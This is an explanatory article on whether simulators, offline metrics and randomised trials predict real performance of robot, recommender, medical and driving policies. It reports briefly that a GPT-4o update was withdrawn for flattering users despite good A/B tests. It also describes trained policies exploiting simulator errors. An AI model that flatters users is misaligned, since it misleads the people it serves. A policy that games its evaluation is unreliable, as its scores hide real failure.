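Researchers pick a task, build a simulated copy of it, and run each policy a few dozen times in both settings from similar starting positions. Policy i has a real score x_i and a simulated score y_i, usually the share of runs in which it completed the task. Three measures summarise how well the two sets of scores agree.

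The Pearson correlation shows how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

r = Σ_i (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ_i (x_i − x̄)² × Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only their order matters.

The third measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), takes into account how much a wrong ranking would cost:

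MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |x_i − x_j| × 1[(y_i < y_j) ≠ (x_i < x_j)]

The last factor is 1 if the simulator and the real robot rank policies i and j in different orders, and 0 otherwise. For each of the N policies, the formula finds the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences, so 0 is the best result.

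Suppose four policies succeed in 40%, 55%, 70% and 80% of real attempts, and in 55%, 70%, 95% and 85% of simulated ones. The simulated results reverse the order of the two best policies. The Pearson correlation is 0.89 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8. The two reversed policies differ by 10 percentage points on the real robot, so the MMRV is (0 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.05.

### Simulators built from video of real scenes

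*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn a few minutes of video of a real scene into a simulation. Software reconstructs the shape and appearance of the room and the robot, a generative model produces the objects from photographs, and a physics engine calculates how everything moves. Each new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

Researchers built simulated copies of six real robot tasks at two institutions. The tasks included stacking blocks and putting scissors in a container. For each task, they ran each policy 20 times on real robots and 50 times in simulation. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 across the tasks, and the lowest was 0.81.

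Jain and colleagues also tried other offline tests on the same policies. The average error in predicting recorded actions, a measure much like the open-loop scores in the driving experiments, had a low correlation with real performance. On Libero, a popular benchmark with hand-built simulated scenes, nearly all the policies succeeded in 90–95% of tasks, although some of them did badly on the real robot. Libero therefore failed to separate good policies from bad ones, which a better offline test was able to do.

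Before the simulated runs, Jain and colleagues trained every policy a little further on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. The main cause seems to be small differences in appearance, such as missing shadows. In an experiment with one policy, combining simulated movement with real camera images did not reduce performance, but combining simulated images with real movement reduced it by about 25%. The extra training also means that the simulator runs a modified policy, so a developer who plans to deploy the original has to assume that the change does not affect its rank.

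Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoid this step in *SimFoundry*. Their system builds the simulated scene automatically from one video, and they test the unmodified policies in it. Over seven tasks, with 25 runs per policy, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV 0.018. They also tested the same policies in their own PolaRiS scenes without the extra training, and got much worse results.

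| Task | Policies | Average real success | Average success in SimFoundry | Pearson, SimFoundry | Pearson, PolaRiS without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.883 | 0.500 |
| Store marker | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.910 | undefined |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.960 | 0.480 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.907 | −0.396 |
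| Marker in cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 0.995 | 0.512 |
| Clear table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.810 | −0.037 |

On the cup task, GR00T N1.6 had the highest success rate of the five policies in PolaRiS (76%) but the lowest on the real robot (68%). On the trash task, every policy failed every PolaRiS run, so the correlation is undefined.

This is weak evidence against PolaRiS as its developers use it, since they also found that it ranks policies badly without the extra training. But it does show that a published correlation applies to the whole procedure that produced it, so another laboratory that builds its own scenes or skips a step can't assume it will get the same agreement.

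### Simulators that generate video

Some newer simulators use a video model instead of a physics engine. The model takes the recent camera images and the robot's next movement, and generates the next image. The policy then chooses another movement based on that image, and the cycle repeats.

Errors also compound in these simulators. Each generated image becomes an input for the next one, and a model trained only on real images has not learned to handle its own flawed ones. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their model partly on images it had reconstructed from noisy versions of real ones. They also included contexts taken directly from the data, because without them the model became worse at following the robot's actions.

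They compared its results with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at different sites test policies on real DROID robots. Each simulated run began with the first images from a real RoboArena episode and lasted 30 seconds. GPT-4o scored each run from 0 to 5 based on one frame per second. Over 4,186 runs of eight policies, the Pearson correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

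The agreement depends partly on how the runs are scored. The generated video often goes wrong when the robot touches an object, which may fall apart or change shape, so the original scoring rules give partial credit for what the policy achieved before the video broke down. The Pearson correlation was 0.901 with plain success rates, and 0.944 with the original rules and a different AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In about 100 runs that people also scored, GPT-4o gave about one point more than they did on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed.

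Seven months earlier, Jain and colleagues had concluded that open-source video models were not yet reliable enough for this purpose. The one they tried, Ctrl-World, had an MMRV of 0.22. The RoboWorld result suggests that this conclusion is out of date. However, predicting a leaderboard may be easier than predicting performance in one kitchen, because a leaderboard averages over many tasks and places. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they included more runs.

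Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a separate video model for each task. Each real task required about 600 recorded episodes of a robot handling the objects, which took one person about six hours to collect. The researchers compared simulated and real scores on four tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray. Ropes and piles are useful to include because physics engines still handle soft objects and complicated contact poorly.

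The correlation was strong on all four tasks, but on three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator than on the real robot. Wang and colleagues argue that developers can still use the simulator to choose between policies if the difference between them is large. That seems right as long as the bias is similar for every policy. However, some of the policies were weak versions saved partway through training, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

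### A perfect ranking with the wrong success rates

The four policies in the earlier example succeed in 40%, 55%, 70% and 80% of real attempts. If the simulator gave 55%, 70%, 85% and 95%, it would overstate every success rate by 15 points. The Pearson and Spearman correlations would still both be exactly 1 and the MMRV would be 0, so none of the three measures would reveal the error.

The error doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the best of the four policies. But the best policy fails in 20% of real attempts and only 5% of simulated ones. A warehouse operator who can tolerate failures in 10% of attempts would accept this policy based on the simulation, and would then have twice as many failures as they can tolerate.

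Adding a constant to every simulated score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes none of the measures. A simulator that reported half of each real success rate would therefore get a perfect result.

SimFoundry's dishware task is a real example, except that here the simulator underestimated success. Two policies completed the task in all 25 real runs but in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. A third succeeded in 40% of real runs and never in the simulator. The MMRV is 0 and the Pearson correlation is 0.883, yet a developer who needed a 90% success rate would have rejected two policies that never failed on the real robot.

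In SimFoundry, the size of the simulator's error depends on the task, so developers can't correct for it by a fixed amount. In the three tasks with three policies each, simulated success was lower than real success by an average of 36 points. In the other four tasks, the average difference was about one point. Developers have to run at least a few policies on the real task to find out which correction a new task needs.

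Ranawaka and colleagues brought simulated results closer to real ones on the three harder tasks by starting the simulated runs with part of the task already done, for example with the drawer open. The average correlation rose from 0.902 to 0.951, and in the marker task the simulated success rates came within 16 points of the real ones. But they compared part of the task in the simulator with the whole task on the real robot. Making the simulated task easier happened to offset the simulator's underestimation of success rates, so there is no reason to expect the rates to match on another task.

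The scores also leave out most kinds of harm. In SimFoundry, a run is a success if the robot completes the listed steps, such as picking up a cup and placing it in a bowl. A robot that knocked over a glass on the way could still pass both in simulation and in reality, so a high correlation between the two sets of scores doesn't show that the simulator predicts such accidents. Even if the researchers counted them, an accident that happens in 1% of runs has a 78% chance of not occurring in 25 real runs. A developer could easily simulate 10,000 runs, but would need a great many real runs to check that the simulator produces accidents at the right rate.

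### Correlations from a handful of policies

A correlation based on three policies can depend on a single run. In SimFoundry's trash task, the policies succeeded in 20%, 48% and 0% of real runs, and in 0%, 4% and 0% of simulated ones. With 25 runs per policy, 4% is one success, so the reported correlation of 0.910 depends on one simulated run in which a robot got a cup into a trash can. If that run had failed, all three simulated success rates would have been 0% and the correlation would have been undefined.

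Five policies is also a small sample, and by a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.91 is about 0.15 to 0.99. For RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 from eight policies, the interval is about 0.94 to 0.998. These intervals are calculated as if the policies were a random sample, but several of the policies come from the same developer and share training data, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

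SimFoundry's seven correlations were all at least 0.81, so together they are stronger evidence than any one alone. The simulator also ranked the weaker policies fairly well. One policy, π0.5, came first or joint first in every task in both settings, which could have accounted for all the high correlations. But leaving it out of the four tasks with five policies still gives correlations between 0.84 and 0.99.

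### Validation on some cases and trust in others

Developers can't validate a simulator without real runs. SimFoundry's comparison required 725 of them, and RoboWorld's relied on a leaderboard that others had built with real robots. Once researchers have shown that a simulator works for some policies and tasks, developers can save money by using it for others without new real runs, but they then have no direct evidence that it is right for those policies and tasks.

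Yash Jangir and colleagues compared RobotArena ∞, a 2025 system that turns recordings of real robots into simulated scenes, with real runs on only one task. Good agreement on that task might not extend to others. Jain and colleagues add that the system can't evaluate policies that use a wrist camera, as most of the best current ones do.

There is fairly good evidence that simulators can be trusted in new rooms when the robot stays the same. Jain and colleagues did the extra training with simulated data from 15 scenes that shared no objects with the six test scenes, and the method worked in all six. RoboWorld's video model was trained on the DROID dataset and tested on scenes from RoboArena. In the Interactive World Simulator study, however, the starting positions came from the same distribution as the video model's training data, so the results don't show how well the simulator works from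 unfamiliar starting positions.

Results are less encouraging when researchers test existing simulators rather than present a new one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with a real DROID robot, using five policies and nine tasks. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. They made 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The average Spearman correlation between simulated and real results was 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. Additional training in REALM raised its correlation to 0.875.

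The averages combine very different results for different types of change. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real robot when the wording changed, but its correlation with the real results was 0 when the lighting and image quality changed. The policy that performed best on the real robot under those visual changes came fourth in VLA-Arena. Each combination of policy, task and change had only five real runs, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

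New objects hurt performance on the real robot the most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance far more than new objects did, and SIMPLER had no test with new objects. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might focus on making a policy robust to new layouts when new objects were the bigger problem on the real robot.

Evaluating a new policy in the simulator it trained in is particularly risky, because training can exploit the simulator's errors. Ranawaka and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to throw away trash using only simulated data. They trained four versions, using one, two, four or ten variants of the objects.

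| Object variants in training | Success in the simulator | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 28% |

The simulated scores are almost identical, so a developer could not have used them to choose between the versions or to find out that one did not work at all. Simulated and real success rates can also be close. When the same robot learned to put a pot on a stove from simulated data with one set of objects, it succeeded in 85% of simulated runs and 91% of real ones. But nobody could have known from the simulated scores alone which of the two tasks would transfer.

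RoboWorld also tests policies in places where no one had run the robots. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to turn real starting images into images of eight unusual settings, including a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. They ran the eight policies in these scenes and found a Pearson correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They infer that the method could reliably evaluate policies before robots go to such places.

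The comparison does not support that inference, because it includes no real runs in a spacecraft or a mine. It shows that changing the background hardly affects how policies rank inside the video model. If dust and poor light in a real mine change which policy works best, a simulator whose ranking still matched the ordinary leaderboard would be wrong.

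## Randomised tests in live recommendation and medicine

Engineers can simulate a robot arm mostly with textbook physics, but no equations of that quality exist for what a viewer will want to watch next month or how a patient with a severe infection will respond to a drug. Developers in recommendation and medicine therefore rely more on records and on live tests that randomly choose who gets the new policy. Companies call these A/B tests, and doctors call them randomised controlled trials.

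Suppose a video service tosses a coin for each viewer to choose between its old policy and a new one. Viewer i would watch Y_i(1) hours under the new policy and Y_i(0) under the old one, but the service can observe only one of the two. Because the coin toss is unrelated to anything about the viewers, the two groups are alike on average, even in unrecorded factors like the temperature that misled the power plant's analyst. The difference between the groups' average hours is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average of Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

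During the test, the new policy also produces its own consequences, which no old log contains. This only works if the service keeps each user on one policy throughout the test. If it randomised again at every visit, each policy would face situations that the other had created. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes tests of a program that ranks stores in a delivery app, and these tests accordingly randomise by user.

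Small effects still take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates close to p, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

independent observations in each group. If 5% of visits lead to a click and a new policy raises that rate by a fifth of a percent of its value, d is 0.0001 and n is 76 million.

### Why predicting the next click is a poor test

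Academic researchers seldom have a platform to run A/B tests on, and *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls offline evaluation the dominant approach in recommender systems research. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the usual offline test is next-item prediction. The tester shows the policy a user's recorded history and checks whether the next item the user clicked or bought is near the top of the policy's ranking. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2022) found 24 papers that evaluated such policies offline, 22 of which used this test.

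In an invented example, a service has always recommended crime dramas to a viewer, who clicks on 20 in the first week, gets bored, and clicks on 10 in each of the next three weeks, for a total of 50. A policy that mixed in documentaries would have got 15 clicks every week, or 60 in total. But nearly every recorded click is on a crime drama, so the old policy scores close to 100% against this record and the better one scores badly. The viewer in the record gets bored whatever the new policy recommends, so the score can't reflect that the new policy would have kept the viewer interested.

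Using a richer reward, such as whether the viewer finished the film, does not solve this. Deffayet and colleagues point out that satisfaction with one item differs from the effect of a whole sequence, such as whether it was varied enough. They also cite experiments in which short-sighted policies matched or beat far-sighted ones on next-item prediction.

The test can also miss dangerous policies. A policy gets credit for ranking the clicked item third, but a live system may show only the top-ranked item, whose value the policy may greatly overestimate. Deffayet and colleagues argue that this is especially likely in reinforcement learning, where an overestimate in one state can spread to the states before it.

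Off-policy evaluation avoids these faults in theory, but developers can misuse it. Deffayet and colleagues warn that a policy trained and evaluated with the same importance weights will look optimal however bad it is. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022), a position paper, argues that simple offline metrics often correlate poorly with live ones, and that the guarantees of off-policy methods depend on assumptions that real platforms cannot meet. It recommends simulation instead, although simulation also relies on assumptions about how users behave.

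### Offline metrics against live results

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) compared offline scores with closed-loop results for eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. The offline scores measured how well each recommender predicted or ranked users' ratings. The closed-loop result was the average rating simulated users gave to the items it recommended. The two were correlated in every environment, but beyond a certain point, better offline scores brought only small gains in ratings.

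The exceptions came largely from feedback. One recommender, TopPop, offers everyone the items with the highest average rating, and another, Random, predicts ratings at random. Their offline ranking scores were almost the same, and their closed-loop results were similar when users' tastes were fixed. But when seeing a topic made users like it more, TopPop did much better, because it changed users' tastes rather than finding out what they already liked. Average liking for each topic started at about 3 on a scale of roughly 0.5 to 5.5, and by the end two topics were above 4.5.

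Krauth and colleagues built their offline dataset by sampling users and items at random. A real log contains mostly items that an earlier recommender selected, so their comparison probably makes offline scores look more reliable than they would be in practice.

Live evidence from companies supports offline metrics more than the theory might suggest. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a two-week test at the online shop OTTO, covering about 26.5 million impressions. Wilm and Normann trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and orders, and gave each of five random groups of users a different setting. A setting with 1% higher recall (the share of recorded next clicks that appeared among its top 20 items) had a click-through rate about 0.9% higher. The rate at which clicks led to orders was 0.2% lower, but the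 shop sold more units overall.

The kind of score that Deffayet and colleagues criticise did predict clicks, at least over two weeks. But the groups all used versions of the same model, so the test gives little evidence about whether the score works for comparing models with different designs. The statistical analysis also treated each impression as a separate observation, although many came from the same user and there were only five levels of recall. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the reported interval of 0.87 to 0.93.

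Off-policy estimates have also done well at Netflix. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) used weighted importance sampling on logs to estimate how much each row of titles on the homepage added to viewing, which Netflix's curators wanted to know. The researchers then removed rows in 11 A/B tests and measured how much viewing was lost. The estimates had an R² of 0.82 with the test results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers chose this estimator after trying several, so the figure may be optimistic. Importance sampling is also well suited to small changes to an existing policy, such as removing a row.

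Other companies report that offline gains shrink or disappear in live tests. *PAIR* (2026) describes a new way for LinkedIn to find candidates for its recommendations of people. The method had a large advantage offline but a smaller one live, partly because a separate program reorders the candidates before anyone sees them. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two live tests of different training methods. The first method improved some offline scores from a reward model, but the four live engagement measures changed by −0.09% to +0.14%, none significantly. The second raised all four significantly, by 0.23% to 0.43%. The tests ran in different weeks against different versions of the production system, so they do not directly show that the second method is better.

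The delivery app's developers say that offline gains from two earlier rankers had consistently led to live gains. Their new ranker then raised the rate of first orders from a store by 5.5% and the overall rate of orders by 0.16%. A company's offline metric can evidently become trustworthy after enough live tests, though only for changes like those it has already tested.

These results are also subject to selection bias. Companies often use offline scores to decide which policies to test live, so they would rarely discover a policy that scores poorly offline but performs well live. Teams also have less reason to write a paper about a live test that failed.

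The selection may become more severe as offline experiments become easier to run. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at LinkedIn that search for better models and found an offline improvement in 28 of 100 production pipelines. The researchers did not run A/B tests, and they name the possible gap between offline and live results as a central limitation.

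Some questions can't be answered offline. A streaming service can check offline whether short written explanations of its recommendations are accurate, but not whether they benefit viewers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test on tens of millions of members that compared showing explanations with showing none. Explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and sessions in which a member found something to play by 0.3%.

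### Predictions that change what they predict

Recommenders retrain on data that their own recommendations helped to create. Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt studied this feedback loop in 2018 by simulating users who know only part of an item's value before choosing it. In the simulations, retraining on this data made users behave more alike without making them better off. A recommender may therefore look more accurate on new data because it has made its users more predictable.

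Nashed and colleagues contrast systems that make predictions with systems that act. Yet a recommender can be nothing more than a program that predicts ratings. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem the name "performative prediction" in 2020. They write the expected error of a model with parameters θ as

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

Here z is a case, ℓ is the error on that case, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases after people have reacted to the model. In ordinary prediction, D does not depend on θ, so a test set collected before release is enough.

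A hypothetical bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults. At its lowest interest rate, 10% of borrowers default. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the actual default rate by half a point. A model trained on the old records predicts 10%, which is correct for those records, but once the bank uses it, 15% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the forecasts converge to 20%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", and prove that retraining converges to one if the error function is well behaved and people's reactions are weak enough.

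The stable model can still be bad. Its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank had predicted no defaults and charged the lowest interest rate, 10% would have defaulted and the squared error would have been 0.10. Monitoring would not expose the problem, because the forecast of 20% matches what happens. To see that the forecast is causing defaults, the bank has to compare it with another one, for example by randomly assigning borrowers to the two forecasts.

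Feedback can also make a useful predictor look bad. Suppose a hospital program flags 100 patients as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and 40 of them would develop it without early treatment. If early treatment prevents half of these cases, only 20 alerts look correct. This effect can't explain missed cases, because patients without an alert get no extra treatment from the program. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert, caught only 33% of sepsis cases in independent validation, a fault that could be found just by checking predictions against outcomes.

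Predictive and sequential systems therefore differ in degree, by how much their outputs change the cases they receive next. The machine-part classifier hardly changes them, the bank's model changes them somewhat, and a recommender changes them a great deal. Perdomo and colleagues' basic setting is still simpler than a sequential one, because the distribution depends only on the current model, so errors cannot compound within an episode.

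### The AI Clinician

Sepsis can progress to septic shock, in which fluids alone no longer maintain a patient's blood pressure, so doctors add drugs called vasopressors. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that suggests doses of both.

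Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, which group patients with similar measurements. Komorowski's team counted how often each state followed each combination of state and dose, which gave them a transition function. They then computed the policy with the best expected survival in that model.

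They built 500 candidate models, evaluated their policies using weighted importance sampling on patients kept out of training, and chose the model whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. Picking the best of 500 estimates risks the optimizer's curse, though they also tested the chosen policy on a second database. They estimated that the policy had a higher value than the doctors' actual treatment, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's suggestions.

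*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* takes this last result to suggest that such dosing improves outcomes far beyond what human clinicians' lifetime experience can achieve, but that does not follow, because doctors may agree with the system more often on patients who are less ill. Suppose the choice of dose makes no difference to survival, and that 100 patients are mildly ill, with a 10% risk of death, and 100 are severely ill, with a 50% risk. If doctors agree with the system on 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones, mortality is 18% where they agreed and 42% where they did not.

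Adjusting for recorded measurements reduces this problem, but Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018 and 2019 that hidden confounding may remain. A doctor who sees that a patient is deteriorating may give more of a drug before any measurement changes, so the drug appears to cause harm. They also warned that importance sampling can leave an estimate that depends on very few patients. For example, a fifth of 17,083 patients is 3,417, and a patient treated for three days with a decision every four hours has 18 decisions. If doctors chose the system's dose 80% of the time at each decision, about 62 of the 3,417 patients would have received the system's doses throughout. With a death rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error for 62 patients is about ten percentage points either way. If doctors agreed with the system only 60% of the time, probably no patient would match throughout.

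In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's suggestions for individual patients and questioned whether they made medical sense. This offline spot check raised doubts that an average estimate of survival would not have raised.

A different policy for early sepsis has the same weakness. In an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) used records from 14 hospitals, with four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations, and again compared the policy with doctors by weighted importance sampling. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier offline work in medicine often used methods that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

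Sepsis research that does not involve AI gives good reason to take confounding seriously. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, found that observational studies of starting vasopressors early had conflicting results, which it attributes mainly to differences in how ill the patients were and in how the studies defined early treatment. Two adequately powered randomised trials both found that starting early does not improve survival in patients as a whole, although some subgroups might benefit.

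Similar doubts apply to OVISS, a newer model for timing the vasopressor vasopressin. *ABC'S of AI* notes that OVISS showed a larger reduction in mortality than earlier research would suggest. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is consistent with no effect. Better timing could explain the larger benefit, but so could confounding.

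### Learned policies in prospective trials

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* tested the AI Clinician on prescribing decisions for 24 patient scenarios. Experiments like this can show whether advice influences prescribers, but not whether it saves patients. A trial of survival would need about 9,600 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 38%, by the earlier formula.

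Blood sugar is easier to study because it responds within hours. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a feasibility trial of a learned policy for setting insulin doses in 16 hospital patients. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, and the patients might well have improved under ordinary care.

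*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of another system, which uses machine learning to recommend each day's insulin. The researchers assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to either the system or senior specialists for five days. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so the system met the trial's standard of being no more than 6 points worse than the specialists.

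In an earlier offline test, this system had also matched senior physicians, so the live trial confirmed the offline result. However, physicians reviewed all 760 recommendations and rejected eight, so the trial didn't test the system acting alone. The outcome data would not show whether any of those eight was dangerous.

Deploying a system without randomisation does not remove confounding. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, covering over 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the patients in the two groups may have differed from the start.

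Researchers can run much larger trials where mistakes do less damage. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages. The other three got one message a day encouraging them to walk, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by reinforcement learning.

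| Extra daily steps with reinforcement learning, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were significant in the first month. However, the researchers had chosen the second month for their main analysis, and none of the four comparisons they had specified for it was significant. The advantage over no messages was significant in the second month, but it was not one of the four. Learning to choose messages may have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the first month's results suggest.

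The analysis included only 7,711 participants, or 57% of those randomised, mainly because many withdrew or had too little step data. Randomisation makes groups alike at the start, but it doesn't keep them alike when people drop out for different reasons. The exit survey is even harder to interpret, because nearly half of the respondents in the group that received no messages said they would recommend the messages to friends or family.

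### What live randomisation misses

The algorithm in the Fitbit trial was rewarded for steps in the 24 hours after each message, so it could learn which message worked that day but not which ones people would tire of. Its advantage shrank in the second month, which a one-month trial would not have shown. Most of the recommendation tests lasted between one and five weeks. *PAIR* acknowledges that effects on subscriptions need longer observation, and five days of insulin treatment cannot show effects on complications that take years to develop.

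A/B tests also usually assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose a shop has 100 units of a scarce product and tests a new recommender on half its customers. They buy 60 units and the other customers buy 40, so the recommender seems to raise sales by 50%. If the shop gives it to everyone, it still sells 100 units. The power plant would have a similar problem if it tested its price cut on half its customers. Total demand would rise by only about half as much as in a full release, so the overload might never happen. News editors also wouldn't rewrite their headlines for a recommender that reaches only 1% of readers.

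The agent itself can cause interference between participants. The Fitbit algorithm learned from everyone in its group, so one person's response could change the messages another received. Lee and colleagues caution that some of their results may therefore look more certain than they are.

Testers can reduce interference by randomising whole groups. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at either a lower or a higher dose of other vasopressors, with each hospital switching strategy during the trial. Researchers could test a learned policy in the same way, although neither of these strategies is one. However, a trial has far fewer hospitals than patients, so chance differences between hospitals matter more.

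Detecting rare harms takes more patients than most trials have. None of the 75 patients assigned to Ying and colleagues' system had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.9% over five days. The trial also excluded people with severe kidney disease or severe infections, who may be at greater risk. A test on millions of viewers has a much larger sample, but the company will find only the rare harms it records.

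A randomised test can miss even a common harm if it measures something else. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model flattered users, although the update's A/B tests had looked good. If a service ran TopPop on people whose tastes changed as in Krauth and colleagues' simulation, an A/B test would show higher ratings, and TopPop would look like a success. The service would have to measure people's tastes before and after to learn that TopPop had narrowed them, and then decide whether it regards that change as a harm.

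## Observing deployed vehicles and counting rare failures

Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. A driverless car could be several times as dangerous as a human driver and still go years without killing anyone. Its developers therefore need to know how far it must drive before a record without deaths is good evidence of safety.

### How many miles a clean record takes

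Suppose a car has the same small probability r of a failure in every mile, and that failures are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, testers need a clean record so long that a car with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

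*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. To show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, since driving all day, every day, at 25 miles an hour, they would cover 21.9 million miles a year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the human rate has since ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4. At its 2022 figure of 1.34, the requirement falls to 224 million miles.

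After all that driving, testers would know only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. A single death along the way would raise the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error for a count of N events is about 1.96/√N. At the human death rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety.

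Estimating the rate of less serious failures takes much less driving. In a mailing-list discussion of these figures, the safety engineer Peter Bishop pointed out that about a million miles would be enough to compare overall crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the driverless cars encounter the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

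### The record of one driverless fleet

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, now has about 4,000 cars, compared with the 100 that Kalra and Paddock assumed. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places.

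| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the human figure is right.

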